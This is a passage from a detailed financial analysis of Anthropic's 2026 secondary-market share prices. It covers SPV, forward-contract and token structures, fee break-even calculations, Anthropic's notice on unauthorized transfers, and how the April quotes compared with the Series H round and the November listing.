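On April 17, the Forge Price was still exactly the main Series G price of $259.14 a share, or $380.01 billion for the whole company. Forge's own estimate was therefore lower than Caplight's. The $1 trillion figure came from Forge's chief executive, Kelly Rodriques, and was separate from the Forge Price.

The same mismatch is small for OpenAI, whose Forge Price on April 17 gave a valuation of $852 billion, close to the $880 billion quoted on April 23. Each company's Forge Price matched its latest funding round, which made little difference for OpenAI because its market price was still near the round price, while Anthropic's had risen well above it. Forge's *April highlights* lists Anthropic among the companies that gained in April, but Anthropic's Forge Price rose only 2% between April 17 and April 30.

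The disagreement was therefore between Caplight's estimate of $688 billion and whatever Rodriques had in mind on April 23. The nine days between them must explain part of it. Bids rose from about $600 billion on April 1 to $1.05 trillion on April 23, and at that pace $688 billion would have grown to about $865 billion in nine days. That pace is probably too fast, because it depends on a single later offer. At the pace of Caplight's own 75% rise over three months, $688 billion would have grown to only $728 billion.

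The report of the $800 billion offers, which came out on the same day as Caplight's figure, is the news most likely to have moved prices in those nine days. A shareholder who read it had a good reason to refuse anything lower. The $30 billion revenue figure and Mythos had come out a week earlier, so they can explain part of the gap only if buyers, or Caplight's smoothed estimate, were slow to react.

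Stock markets were also rising. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index gained 15.69% in April, according to Forge. Spread evenly over the month, that is about 4.5% in nine days, which is equivalent to $31 billion at Caplight's valuation.

Nine days can't be the whole explanation, because Hiive's estimate was 81% above Caplight's on a single day, April 14.

OpenAI's valuations give a rough measure of how much Caplight and Forge differed at about the same time. Forge valued OpenAI at $880 billion, 13% above the $778 billion that Caplight's July report implies for April. Adding 13% to Caplight's Anthropic valuation gives $779 billion. Including the rise over nine days brings it to between $824 billion and $979 billion. A fast rise would therefore nearly close the gap with Forge's Anthropic figure, while a slow one would leave about $176 billion. The 13% may not apply to Anthropic, because OpenAI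 had too many sellers and Anthropic had too few.

Differences in the data could explain the rest. Rodriques may have been describing recent orders, since his figure falls within the range that others quoted that day, while Caplight also uses closed trades, whose prices can be weeks old. Share counts probably mattered less. Forge was still using 1.466 billion shares on April 17, and if Caplight was using the older count of 1.298 billion, switching to Forge's count would raise Caplight's valuation to $777 billion.

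The table below marks what the published evidence establishes. The amounts overlap and can't be added together.

| Possible cause | Documented or inferred | Possible size |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing an estimate with a spoken remark | Documented: the Forge Price gave $380 billion on April 17 | Not known |
| Rising bids over nine days | Rise documented, pace inferred | $40 billion to $177 billion |
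| News of the $800 billion offers | Date documented, effect inferred | Part of the rise in bids |
| Rising stock markets | Rise documented, effect on Anthropic inferred | About $31 billion |
| General differences between the two platforms' figures | Inferred from OpenAI | About $91 billion |
| Lag from smoothing in Caplight's estimate | Inferred | Not known |
| Recent orders against older trades | Inferred | Not known |
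| Different share counts | Inferred | Up to about $89 billion |

Without a Caplight estimate for April 23, we cannot tell how much of the gap came from the nine days between the estimates and how much came from differences in the data.

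## What did a buyer get at these prices?

Many of the people who bought into Anthropic in April 2026 got an interest in an SPV, a promise of shares later or a crypto token instead of shares. Each of these usually gave them a weaker claim than a share would have. Fees could also raise a buyer's break-even valuation from $688 billion to well over $800 billion.

### Shares, SPV interests, forward contracts and tokens

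When Anthropic's board approves a sale of existing shares, the company records the buyer as a stockholder, who can then enforce the shares' rights directly against Anthropic. Delaware law also gives stockholders a limited right to inspect company records. Large investors can negotiate for regular financial statements, but someone who buys common stock from a former employee usually gets little more information than the law requires.

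An SPV investor has a contract with a fund. Vested Finance, an investing platform, tells customers that they would typically invest in Anthropic by becoming limited partners in a Delaware SPV that indirectly holds shares. Anthropic's share register would show the SPV. The investor can hold the SPV's manager to the fund agreement but can't demand anything from Anthropic, and gets only the information about the company that the manager passes on.

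If a second SPV buys an interest in the first, its investors depend on two managers. Garfinkle (2026), in *Inside the fraud-ripe feeding frenzy to snag Anthropic shares*, writes that even with two layers, buyers may not know whose shares they are paying for. One market insider told her of several Anthropic SPVs with more than four layers.

In a forward contract, the seller takes the money now and promises to deliver the shares later. An employee might accept $469,000 for 1,000 shares and agree to hand them over once Anthropic is public. The employee remains the registered shareholder until then, so the board has no transfer to approve. Some SPVs hold such agreements with authorized shareholders instead of holding shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026), and companies find them nearly impossible to police. The buyer has to trust the seller to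 deliver, and the seller has more reason to back out as the price rises.

Token owners usually have the least direct exposure to the shares. A PreStocks token gives only indirect exposure to shares held through an SPV, according to CoinMarketCap's *Anthropic and OpenAI Warn Pre-IPO Token Structures Are Invalid*.

| What the buyer holds | Name on Anthropic's register | What the buyer can enforce | Information the buyer receives |
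|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, with board approval | The buyer | Stockholder rights, against Anthropic | Limited inspection rights, or more if negotiated |
| Interest in an SPV | The SPV | The fund agreement, against the SPV and its manager | Whatever the manager passes on |
| Interest in an SPV that holds another SPV | The first SPV | The fund agreement, against the second SPV only | Whatever both managers pass on |
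| Forward contract | The seller | The promise to deliver, against the seller | Usually nothing from Anthropic |
| Token backed by an SPV | The SPV, if it holds shares | The issuer's terms | Whatever the issuer publishes |

### How fees change the break-even valuation

In early 2026, Select's *Anthropic (4)*, a listing on an investment site for wealthy members, offered existing preferred shares through an SPV at the Series G valuation of $350 billion. Investors would pay a one-time fee of 15% plus 15% of any profit, known as carried interest or "carry". Payment was due on February 3.

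Select's listing does not mention an annual fee, but other SPVs charge one. Goldman Sachs put clients into the Series G round through a single-company fund with a 1.25% management fee, according to FStech's *Banks charged ‘sharply different’ fees to customers for Anthropic investment access*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. The example below adds that rate to Select's terms.

Suppose an investor buys $100,000 of Anthropic shares through an SPV at Caplight's $688 billion valuation and holds them for three years. The upfront fee is $15,000 and the annual fees add up to $3,750, so the investor pays $118,750 in total. To get that back, the investor needs a gain of $18,750 after the manager has taken 15% of it:

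**$18,750 ÷ 0.85 = $22,059**

The shares must therefore rise 22%, to $122,059:

**$688 billion × 1.2206 = about $840 billion**

Now suppose the investor buys through a second SPV that charges the same fees. The second SPV pays $118,750 for its stake in the first and charges its own investor 18.75% of that, or $22,266. The investor has now paid $141,016 for $100,000 of shares. The calculation runs backwards through the chain:

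**Second SPV must receive: $118,750 + $22,266 ÷ 0.85 = $144,945**

**Shares must be worth: $100,000 + $44,945 ÷ 0.85 = $152,876**

**Break-even valuation: $688 billion × 1.5288 = about $1.05 trillion**

A two-layer buyer at Caplight's price would therefore break even only if Anthropic reached the valuation of the highest bid reported in April. If the shares doubled, a direct buyer would make 100%, a one-layer buyer 56% and a two-layer buyer 24%.

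The example assumes that managers calculate carry on the gain in value of what they bought. Some agreements let investors recover their fees first. In that case no carry is due at the break-even point, which falls to $817 billion with one layer and $970 billion with two.

The break-even price is $573 a share with one layer and $717 with two. At the May share count of 1.638 billion, and assuming Anthropic issues no new shares, those prices correspond to valuations of $938 billion and $1.18 trillion.

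Paying full fees to two layers of SPVs may be unusually expensive. The insider who spoke to Garfinkle described a chain of SPVs that together charged 20% upfront, 2% a year and more than 30% of profits. Those fees are high, but the upfront and annual portions come to 26% over three years, compared with 41% in the two-layer example.

Wealthier investors paid far less in fees. Goldman took 17.5% of profits only if returns reached 8%, and Morgan Stanley charged a flat 1%, with no management fee or carry, according to Delfineo's *Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley charged sharply different fees* (2026). Goldman's clients for this service had accounts averaging around $70 million. They were buying new shares at the February price, but the table applies each set of fees to a purchase at $688 billion.

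| Terms | Break-even valuation after three years |
|---|---|
| Shares bought directly, with no fees | $688 billion |
| Morgan Stanley's flat 1% | $695 billion |
| Goldman Sachs's terms | $714 billion |
| One SPV: Select's terms plus 1.25% a year | $840 billion |
| The chain described to Garfinkle | At least $944 billion |
| Two SPVs: Select's terms plus 1.25% a year, charged twice | $1.05 trillion |

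The upfront fee alone affects how the April quotes compare. An investor who paid a 15% fee on top of a $688 billion valuation was in effect buying at $791 billion, about the valuation at which venture firms were offering to buy new shares from Anthropic that week.

### Anthropic's notice on unauthorized sales

Anthropic says many of these purchases are worthless. Anthropic (2026) published a notice on unauthorized stock sales on February 11, the day before it announced the Series G round. The current version covers preferred and common stock, and any interest in either. Under the notice, a transfer the board has not approved is "void and will not be recognized on our books and records". The buyer does not become a stockholder and has no stockholder rights.

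The notice bars SPVs from acquiring Anthropic stock and prohibits offers to invest in Anthropic's past or future funding rounds through an SPV. It warns that forward contracts and tokenized securities may have no value because of the transfer restrictions. It says that anyone offered even an indirect stake should "assume that it is invalid".

The notice got most of its attention three months later. On May 12, Anthropic updated it to name eight firms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Warns Investors to Avoid Certain Secondary Markets* (2026). Quartz (2026) lists them as Open Door Partners, Unicorns Exchange, Pachamama, Lionheart Ventures, Hiive, Forge Global, Sydecar and Upmarket. Forge and Hiive were sources of April's price figures, and Sydecar handled the SPV offer in the fee example.

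Forge and Hiive told Axios that they only facilitate transfers the issuer has approved, and Forge asked Anthropic to remove it from the list in Anthropic's notice. According to Beluga's *Anthropic voids tokenized equity*, the notice had named "new offerings" on Forge and Hiive, and Forge said Anthropic had included it by mistake. Anthropic had removed Forge and Lionheart by May 22, when Garfinkle's article appeared. By August 11, only Unicorns Exchange remained. Anthropic cautions that removing a firm doesn't mean it approves of that firm's investment vehicles.

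In May, Anthropic wrote that third parties selling its shares to the public were "likely either engaged in fraud" or offering something that might have no value, as quoted in *Anthropic Warns Tokenized Stocks Are Void amid Booming Trade in Pre-IPO Tokens* (2026). By August, it had also removed the reference to fraud from that sentence.

It is less clear what an April buyer could have learned from the February version of the notice. Garfinkle describes it as already ruling out SPVs, while Bloomberg Government mentions only a warning about fake share certificates. The transfer restrictions were in Anthropic's bylaws, but April buyers had no list of platforms to avoid.

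The update alarmed people who thought they owned part of the company. "Are we screwed?" one investor asked in a WhatsApp chat for family offices, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Stock Crackdown Jolts Buyers in Pre-IPO AI Startups* (2026). Schaffer, an adviser quoted in InvestmentNews' *Advisors weigh in on pre-IPO risks in the wake of Anthropic announcement*, thought clients who had bought through an unauthorized platform were most likely out of luck.

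### Could Anthropic enforce the ban?

The ban on SPVs is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own shareholder list. Garfinkle calls it common knowledge that the list includes SPVs. Goldman's fund for its clients was an SPV, and Private Banker International's *Wall Street banks offered Anthropic access on sharply different fees* reports that Goldman received an allocation in the February round. TelecomLive's *OpenAI-rival Anthropic sets limits on how investors can participate* reports that the venture firm Menlo Ventures also used an SPV in an earlier round, before Anthropic told it in 2025 to invest its own capital instead. Anthropic has therefore accepted at least some SPVs. The most natural reading of the notice is that it targets those the board never approved, although Anthropic did not word it that way.

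Under Delaware law, a company generally can't impose a transfer restriction on shares someone already holds unless that holder agrees. Axios also notes this complication. Some early shareholders might therefore be free to sell, depending on when they got their shares and what they signed.

Specialists also disagree about resold SPV interests. PitchBook's analysts write that only the SPV on the capitalization table needs board approval, while OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance chiefs, treats interests resold to a third layer of buyers as void. Anthropic's phrase "any interest in Anthropic stock" supports the stricter view. It is unclear whether a court would apply that view to the resale of a fund interest two steps removed from the shares.

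Axios predicted in May that Anthropic would do little to enforce the ban, because the legal work to remove some small investors could delay its stock market listing. SPV offers continued. In November, a seller was offering more than $1 billion of existing shares through an SPV at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $1.6 trillion, plus a fee, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *Anthropic Isn’t Public Yet, but Access Already Comes With a Markup* (Lasmarias, 2026).

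The worst outcome for an April buyer was to have invested in an SPV that had paid for shares in a transfer Anthropic had not approved. In Anthropic's view, the original holder would still own the shares, and the SPV's investors would have to recover their money from that holder or from the SPV's manager. An investor in an SPV that Anthropic had accepted as a shareholder was much safer, but many buyers could not check which kind of SPV they were in.

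### The fall in token prices

Token prices fell within hours of the May notice. The Anthropic PreStocks token dropped about 38%, to around $879, according to The Block's *Anthropic, OpenAI tokenized PreStocks on Solana plunge after unauthorized equity transfer warnings* (2026). CoinMarketCap reports a 34% fall over seven days. OpenAI issued a similar warning that week, and the PreStocks token for its shares fell by between 39% and 46%.

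A 38% fall to $879 means the token had cost about $1,418 before the update. It had cost about $900 on April 14, so the fall erased roughly one month's gains. Someone who bought in mid-April and held was down only about 2%.

Other bets on Anthropic's value held up better than the PreStocks token, which was supposed to have shares behind it. Bankless' *Anthropic slams tokenized equity instruments* reports that perpetual futures on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid fell 23% and then recovered. These contracts track a price and have no expiry date and no shares behind them. Anthropic markets on Polymarket barely moved. The PreStocks token initially fell nearly 50% and was still down 35%.

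The contrast suggests that traders valued Anthropic as highly as before but doubted that the token's owners had a valid claim to any of it. If that doubt were the only cause, a 35% discount would mean that traders saw about a one-in-three chance of losing everything. That is probably too high for SPV interests in general, because the token had been expensive to begin with and its total market value was only about $8.3 million after the fall.

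Selling was another problem for token owners. TradeBytes (2026) reported that PreStocks had about $351,000 in crypto assets available to redeem Anthropic tokens, enough for about 4% of them at the lower price. It also noted that the platform lacked audited proof of its holdings.

### Fraud cases and warnings

The most prominent fraud case involving Anthropic's name concerns sales made before April 2026. In August, the SEC (2026) charged Andrew Spaventa and three of his companies with defrauding retail investors in a $74 million scheme that ran from about December 2020 to June 2025. It alleges that they sold investors funds that were supposed to hold shares in private companies, and charged them hidden fees. Fortune's *AI gets its own boiler room scandal* (2026) reports that more than 100 agents made thousands of calls and that Anthropic was among the companies they pitched. *Boiler room raised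 $74 million selling retirees SpaceX, Anduril, Anthropic, and Perplexity* (Gerut, 2026) reports that many of the customers were retirees.

The collapse of the trading platform Linqto shows what can go wrong even when an SPV holds shares. Linqto sold its customers SPV units, and more than 13,000 of them had invested over $450 million by the time it went bankrupt in 2025. A U.S. Department of Justice indictment alleges that its founder, William Sarris, charged excessive, undisclosed markups and sold shares allocated to customers without telling them. Investors in any SPV depend on its manager in the same way, though the case is not specifically about Anthropic.

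*Anthropic Pre-IPO Shares Offer?* (Stone, 2026) summarizes SEC and FINRA warnings about cruder schemes, such as sellers offering shares they don't own. Warning signs include a "limited allocation", pressure to decide quickly and a request for payment in crypto. Anthropic's notice also warns of fake stock certificates and advises buyers to ask for proof that the board approved the transfer.

Outright fraud may be rarer than exaggeration. Clara Vydyanath, who used to run investments at Hiive, told Garfinkle that she saw little fraud around Anthropic shares but "a lot of misrepresentation". Hari Raghavan, an investor who is starting a fund with Vydyanath, compared it to people embellishing their resumes. Both work in this market and have an interest in its reputation. Garfinkle expects "waves of fraud" to emerge.

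### Do contested claims belong in a price estimate?

The price of an SPV interest differs from the price of a share in two ways. Fees make the interest more expensive, while the risk that the claim is void makes it cheaper. An estimate of the share price has to correct for both:

**Share price = (price paid − fees) ÷ (1 − chance that the claim is worthless)**

Suppose a buyer pays $500 for an interest in one share, including a 15% fee. Without the fee, the price is about $435. If the buyer saw a 10% chance of losing everything, an undisputed share would be worth about $483. With the February share count, $500 a share corresponds to a valuation of $733 billion, $435 to $637 billion and $483 to $708 billion.

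Caplight adjusts closed trades for SPV fees, but none of the platforms has published a correction for the legal risk. A platform that removes the fees but ignores the risk will underestimate the share price. The size of that error is unknown because it depends on how worried buyers were. Many buyers may not have been worried in April, before Anthropic named any firms.

A price estimate should include at least some SPV interests, because without them it would rest on very few trades. An interest in an SPV that Anthropic recognizes as a shareholder is also close to a share once the platform has removed the fees.

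Platforms have good reason to ignore token prices. If one PreStocks token had represented one share, its price before the May notice would have valued Anthropic at about $2.1 trillion, twice the highest bid reported in April. None of the four platform estimates lists token prices among its inputs, so the token's fall is no reason to distrust Caplight's $688 billion estimate. Forward contracts fall somewhere between SPV interests and tokens, because their price also reflects how much the buyer trusts the seller.

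Forge and Hiive may well complete only approved transfers, but a holder can post an ask before finding out whether the board would allow the sale. According to Garfinkle, different brokers also repeatedly offered the same blocks of Anthropic shares. Several asks in a platform's data could therefore come from one seller, who might not be able to deliver. Most of the April figures were bids, asks or estimates based partly on them, so these problems matter more than whether completed trades were valid.

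### Did the restrictions raise or lower prices?

Transfer restrictions should raise the price of approved shares, because fewer of them reach the market. They should also lower the price of contested claims, whose buyers run a greater risk of ending up with nothing because the transfer wasn't approved.

RealClearMarkets' *With Anthropic, Do Investors Own What They Think They Own?* (2026) argues that Anthropic limited staff sales because they could lower the price of its next funding round. That is possible, but Anthropic had just let staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in its tender offer. OnlyCFO gives more ordinary reasons for companies to restrict transfers: to know who their shareholders are, to avoid the disclosure duties that come with having too many, and to keep secondary prices from raising the 409A valuation.

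Prices after the May update fit the idea that restrictions made approved shares more expensive. Vydyanath told Garfinkle that by September, Anthropic had tightened its process for admitting new shareholders. Fund managers who already held shares were selling them in blocks of $20 million to $100 million. Vydyanath thought it was difficult to buy in with less than $25 million, and put the valuation at $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Caplight also estimated it at about $1.4 trillion.

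Anthropic had raised money at a $965 billion valuation in May, and its revenue had kept growing, so prices would probably have risen even without the tighter rules. A high minimum purchase shuts out smaller buyers, which reduces demand for approved shares and offsets part of the effect on supply.

In April, the shortage of approved shares probably affected quoted prices more than the legal risk did. Holders were turning down offers, and few reports from that month mention buyers asking for a discount because their claim might be void. But the restrictions can't explain the timing of the rise, since they were already in place in January.

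## Did later prices bear out the April quotes?

Anyone who bought Anthropic shares at Caplight's $688 billion valuation in mid-April had a paper gain of 77% at the November listing price and about 169% by December 4. A buyer at $1 trillion was up 22% and about 85% at those same points. But these gains don't show which April figure was right, because Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in between. The late-May funding round is a better test because it came only six weeks after Caplight's figure. The share price in that round was between the two April quotes.

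### The Series H round

Anthropic raised $65 billion on May 28 at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Forge Global lists a main price of $589.01 a share. That is 26% above the $469 implied by Caplight's estimate and 14% below the $682 implied by the $1 trillion figure from Forge's chief executive, Kelly Rodriques.

The Series H pre-money valuation was $900 billion, about what Bloomberg had reported investors were offering at the end of April. The highest secondary quotes were well above that. The growth fund that bid at a $1.05 trillion valuation offered about $716 a share, 22% more than the Series H investors paid five weeks later.

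The Forge Price, by contrast, was too low, and by a much larger margin. On April 30 it was $264.57, less than half the price investors paid four weeks later.

### Why the valuation rose more than the share price

Between Caplight's estimate and the Series H round, Anthropic's valuation rose 40% but its share price rose only 26%. The rest of the increase came from a larger number of shares:

**Valuation: $965 billion ÷ $688 billion = 1.40**

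**Price per share: $589.01 ÷ $469 = 1.26**

**Share count: 1.638 billion ÷ 1.466 billion = 1.12**

The share count grew by about 172 million. Forge lists 101 million new shares at the main Series H price. Amazon's and Google's April investments would account for another 58 million if both companies paid February's price. That leaves about 13 million, which could be new stock for staff.

The 163 million shares probably came from Amazon's convertible notes. The fully diluted February count must have already included most of them, because adding them all in May would have raised the total by at least 264 million shares.

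Dilution matters even more for a buyer at $1 trillion, who paid a valuation only 3.6% above that of the Series H but lost 14% per share.

### Secondary prices in July and September

By July 10, secondary-market shares implied a valuation of $1.2 trillion, according to *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026), which relays a Business Insider report. At the May share count, that is about $732 a share. The valuation was 20% above the $1 trillion quotes of April, but the share price was only 7% higher.

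Anthropic's run-rate revenue had risen from $30 billion in early April to more than $47 billion in May, so Dina is wrong to say that no new revenue or product justified the price. Dina also attributes the price to a near-total absence of sellers, and that shortage was real.

The September valuations from Caplight and the investor Clara Vydyanath, $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion, equal $794 to $855 a share using the May share count. Vydyanath also told Garfinkle that Anthropic "feels overpriced" and OpenAI underpriced.

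### The stock split

Anthropic replaced each Class A and Class N share with ten new ones on September 17, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), a Chinese news report published the day Anthropic filed its S-1. A split changes the price of a share but not the value of anyone's holding. To compare an April price with a price after the listing, divide the April price by ten:

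**Caplight's estimate: $469 ÷ 10 = $46.90**

**The $1 trillion quote: $682 ÷ 10 = $68.20**

**Series H: $589.01 ÷ 10 = $58.90**

Without this adjustment, the November listing price of $83 looks like a fall of more than 80% from April.

The share counts support the ten-for-one ratio. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives a first-day closing price of $97.17 and a market value of about $1.75 trillion, which implies 18.0 billion shares. Anthropic sold about 1.4 billion of those as new shares in the listing. At ten for one, the other 16.6 billion equal 1.66 billion shares before the split, 1% more than the May count.

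### The listing

Anthropic priced its offering at $83 a share on November 18, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The banks that sold the offering used their option to buy extra stock, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Existing holders supplied only 2% of those shares.

Seven technology companies, including Google, also bought 313 million non-voting shares privately at the same $83. Google had invested $10 billion in April at the February valuation, probably at $259.14 a share, or $25.91 after the split. If that price is right, Google paid about 3.2 times as much per share in November, and its April investment was worth about $32 billion at the listing price.

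The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed the first day 17% above the offer price. Companies often set the offer price below what the public will pay, partly to make sure every share sells. The offer price is therefore a negotiated figure, like the price of a funding round, and the closing price is better evidence of what buyers in an open market were willing to pay.

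### Two market values for one closing price

*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put the company's value $450 billion lower than the Associated Press did, although both reported nearly the same closing price. The lower valuation implies about 13.4 billion shares, compared with 18.0 billion for the Associated Press's figure.

On December 3, 东方财富网's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) reported a price of $118.855 and a market value of $1.57 trillion, which implies the same narrow count, 13.2 billion shares. Neither report explains its count. The count may leave out non-voting Class N stock, or staff options and other shares not yet issued.

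The wider share count matches the April valuations better, because funding rounds and platforms normally use fully diluted shares. From Caplight's $688 billion to the first-day close, the valuation rose 89% using Bhuiyan's figure and 154% using the Associated Press's. The share price rose 107%.

### Trading since the listing

On the second day, the shares fell 8.77% to $88.65, according to webindia123's *Anthropic shares fall nearly 9% to USD 88.65* (2026). The following week they dropped as low as $73.85, 11% below the offer price. They recovered quickly and closed at $106.45 on November 30, after a one-day gain of 15.9%, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

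The shares closed at about $121 on December 3, 46% above the offer price. That close is calculated from 第一财经's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026), which put the stock at $123.93 early on December 4, up 2.39% from the previous close. Minutes later, the stock had fallen to $114.44 from that morning's high of $124.17, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. With 18.0 billion shares, that drop erased about $175 billion of value.

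The shares rose 4.1% on December 4 to a record close, according to 商业侦探社 (2026), in *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？*, an AI-generated market summary on the Chinese portal Sina. That puts the close at about $126, 52% above the offer price. The other big AI stocks fell that day. According to the summary, Anthropic's shares rose because the company will join the Nasdaq-100 index on December 21, and funds that track the index have to buy them.

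The public market is far more active than the one that produced the April quotes. 商业侦探社 puts trading in Anthropic at $21.6 billion on December 4 alone, while Caplight tracked $4.7 billion of trades in all private companies over a year. But the listing put only about 6% of Anthropic's shares on the market, and existing shareholders usually have to sign lock-up agreements that stop them from selling for some months after a listing. A shortage of shares may therefore still be holding the price up, as it probably did in April.

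### What the April buyers gained

The table below converts the April quotes to post-split prices and compares them with three later prices. It uses the February share count to convert quotes given as valuations, uses $126 for December 4, and assumes no fees.

| April quote | Price after the split | Series H, $58.90 | Listing price, $83 | December 4, about $126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forge Price, $388 billion | $26.46 | +123% | +214% | +376% |
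| Bids at about $600 billion | $40.90 | +44% | +103% | +208% |
| Caplight, $688 billion | $46.90 | +26% | +77% | +169% |
| Ask at $960 billion | $65.50 | −10% | +27% | +92% |
| Forge's chief executive, $1 trillion | $68.20 | −14% | +22% | +85% |
| Bid at $1.05 trillion | $71.60 | −18% | +16% | +76% |
| Ask at $1.15 trillion | $78.40 | −25% | +6% | +61% |
| Hiive, $849 a share | $84.90 | −31% | −2% | +48% |

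$100,000 invested at Caplight's valuation would have been worth about $177,000 at the listing price and $269,000 on December 4. The same amount invested at a $1 trillion valuation would have been worth $122,000 and then $185,000.

Few people could have made exactly these returns. Caplight's $469 was probably an estimate, so there may have been no seller at that price, and holders certainly wanted far more than the Forge Price. Buyers whose shares were under a lock-up also could not have sold them on December 4.

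SPV fees would have reduced the gains but not eliminated them. With the fees in the earlier example, a buyer at $688 billion needed a post-split price of $57.30 to break even through one SPV, or $71.70 through two. The shares have not traded below either price since the listing, although the November low of $73.85 was close to the second. A buyer whose SPV turns out not to own any shares would not have these gains.

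An employee who kept 1,000 shares in the spring tender instead of selling them for about $259,000 had 10,000 shares after the split, worth $830,000 at the listing price.

### A good measurement or a good forecast?

The later gains show that April was a good time to buy, but not that $688 billion was too low. A price estimate for April 14 was accurate if a buyer and an approved seller would have agreed on that price that day, whether or not it matched prices months later.

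Hiive's April 14 figure of $849 a share equals $84.90 after the split, which is within 3% of the listing price seven months later. No other April quote came closer. But Series H investors paid 31% less in May, when Anthropic had more revenue per share. Hiive's figure was probably too high for April, and later growth happened to bring the share price close to it.

Even a perfect April price would have risen when results beat expectations, and a little with time, because investors want a return for waiting. The Series H price makes a rough test possible. If April buyers expected tenfold yearly growth to continue from the $30 billion announced on April 6, by May 28 they would have expected:

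**$30 billion × 10^(52/365) = $41.6 billion**

The actual figure had passed $47 billion, at least 13% more. Raising Caplight's $469 by 13% gives $530, and the Series H price was 11% above that, so Caplight's estimate may have been about a tenth too low. But large investors may have paid extra for preferred stock and for a large block of shares. April buyers may also have expected slower growth. If they had expected only $37 billion by late May, the surprise would account for the whole rise in price.

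The $1 trillion quote fares worse on the same test. Revenue beat a very demanding forecast, yet large investors paid 14% less than $682 a share.

I think underpricing of the Series H shares is only a partly convincing defense of the $1 trillion figure. Companies sometimes accept a lower price to get the investors they want, and by July the secondary price was 24% above the round. But that July price was only 7% above $682, although revenue had grown by more than half.

 

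### The news after April

By the time of the listing, Anthropic was a much larger business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which is $67 billion a year. The valuation had grown roughly in line with revenue:

| Price | Valuation | Annual revenue rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplight, April 14 | $688 billion | $30 billion | 22.9 |
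| Forge's chief executive, April 23 | $1 trillion | $30 billion | 33.3 |
| Series H, May 28 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| Listing price, November 18 | $1.5 trillion | $67 billion | 22.3 |

The $1.5 trillion figure comes from Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). The November multiple is slightly too high compared with the others because it uses a quarterly average of revenue, which is lower than the latest month's when revenue is growing.

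Caplight's multiple was close to what investors paid in both later deals, which is some evidence that it was accurate. However, Anthropic was growing faster in April, and faster growth normally justifies a higher multiple. The $1 trillion quote implied a multiple about 50% higher than the listing did. By December 4 public investors were paying a multiple similar to that quote's, about 34 times the third-quarter rate, so the April buyers at $1 trillion were not the only ones willing to pay such a high multiple.

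The S-1 also gave outsiders the figures to settle the question about costs, which they could not do in April. Mowshowitz reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year and $131 billion on hand. Anthropic recorded a loss of about $80 billion in the filing because its rising share price forced it to put a higher value on its convertible notes.

Some of the news was bad. Revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz links the slowdown partly to complaints about Anthropic's models and stronger competition from OpenAI. Estimates of the company's value on prediction markets fell by about 4%. Anthropic had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. An April buyer could have foreseen some of this, but probably not the timing or the amounts.

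### Secondary prices before Anthropic's other deals

Three earlier secondary valuations of Anthropic can also be compared with the next price the company set. The July 2025 figure, about $185 billion, is inferred from Dina's $1.2 trillion, which was a 550% rise in a year. The comparisons use pre-money valuations because the new money had not arrived when people were trading.

| Secondary valuation | Next deal | Pre-money valuation | Secondary valuation by comparison |
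|---|---|---|---|
| About $185 billion, July 2025 | Series F, September 2025 | $170 billion | 9% higher |
| About $393 billion, January 2026 | Series G, February 2026 | $350 billion | 12% higher |
| $688 billion, April 2026 | Series H, May 2026 | $900 billion | 24% lower |
| About $1.4 trillion, September 2026 | Listing, November 2026 | About $1.38 trillion | 1% higher |

Only the April estimate was off by more than 12%, and it came just after the revenue announcement, when a smoothed estimate was most likely to lag. The September estimate almost exactly matched the listing price, although the shares then rose from $73.85 to $124.17 in under two weeks.

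Four comparisons are too few to show that secondary prices predict deals, and they are not independent tests. Traders hear about funding talks before a round closes, and a company's bankers can look at secondary prices when they set a listing price. Platforms may also revise their past estimates, so the July 2025 figure could partly reflect the September round.

### Cases where secondary prices were too high

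OpenAI's secondary price at the end of 2025 was a poor guide to its next round. Augment's year-end estimate was about $981 billion, assuming the same share count as in Smalera's March conversion, but the round valued the company at $852 billion, including the new money. Interest recovered after a weak first quarter, and Dina gives a secondary valuation of about $908 billion for July, still below the year-end estimate.

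The MSCI study of Zanbato's prices shows the same thing across a much larger group. A company that raised no money in between and matched the study's median both in May 2021 (48% above its last round) and in June 2023 (50% below) would have lost about two-thirds of its price:

**0.50 ÷ 1.48 = 0.34**

Many companies raised money in those two years, so the calculation doesn't give the typical loss. But many people who bought near the 2021 peak clearly overpaid, and neither eager buyers nor scarce shares protected them.

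SpaceX is the closest comparison for the listing itself. It went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and ended its first day at $2.1 trillion, a gain of about 19%. By the time Anthropic listed, SpaceX had fallen to about $1.95 trillion, ABC News reports. Its first-day buyers had lost money, but buyers at the offer price were still ahead, so whether an earlier secondary purchase had paid off would depend on which of these prices it was compared with.

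Successful listings also make secondary buying look better than it generally is. Companies tend to go public when investors want their shares, and a company whose value has collapsed may delay its listing for years or never list. A study of listings alone leaves out that company's secondary buyers, who have no public price to compare with what they paid.
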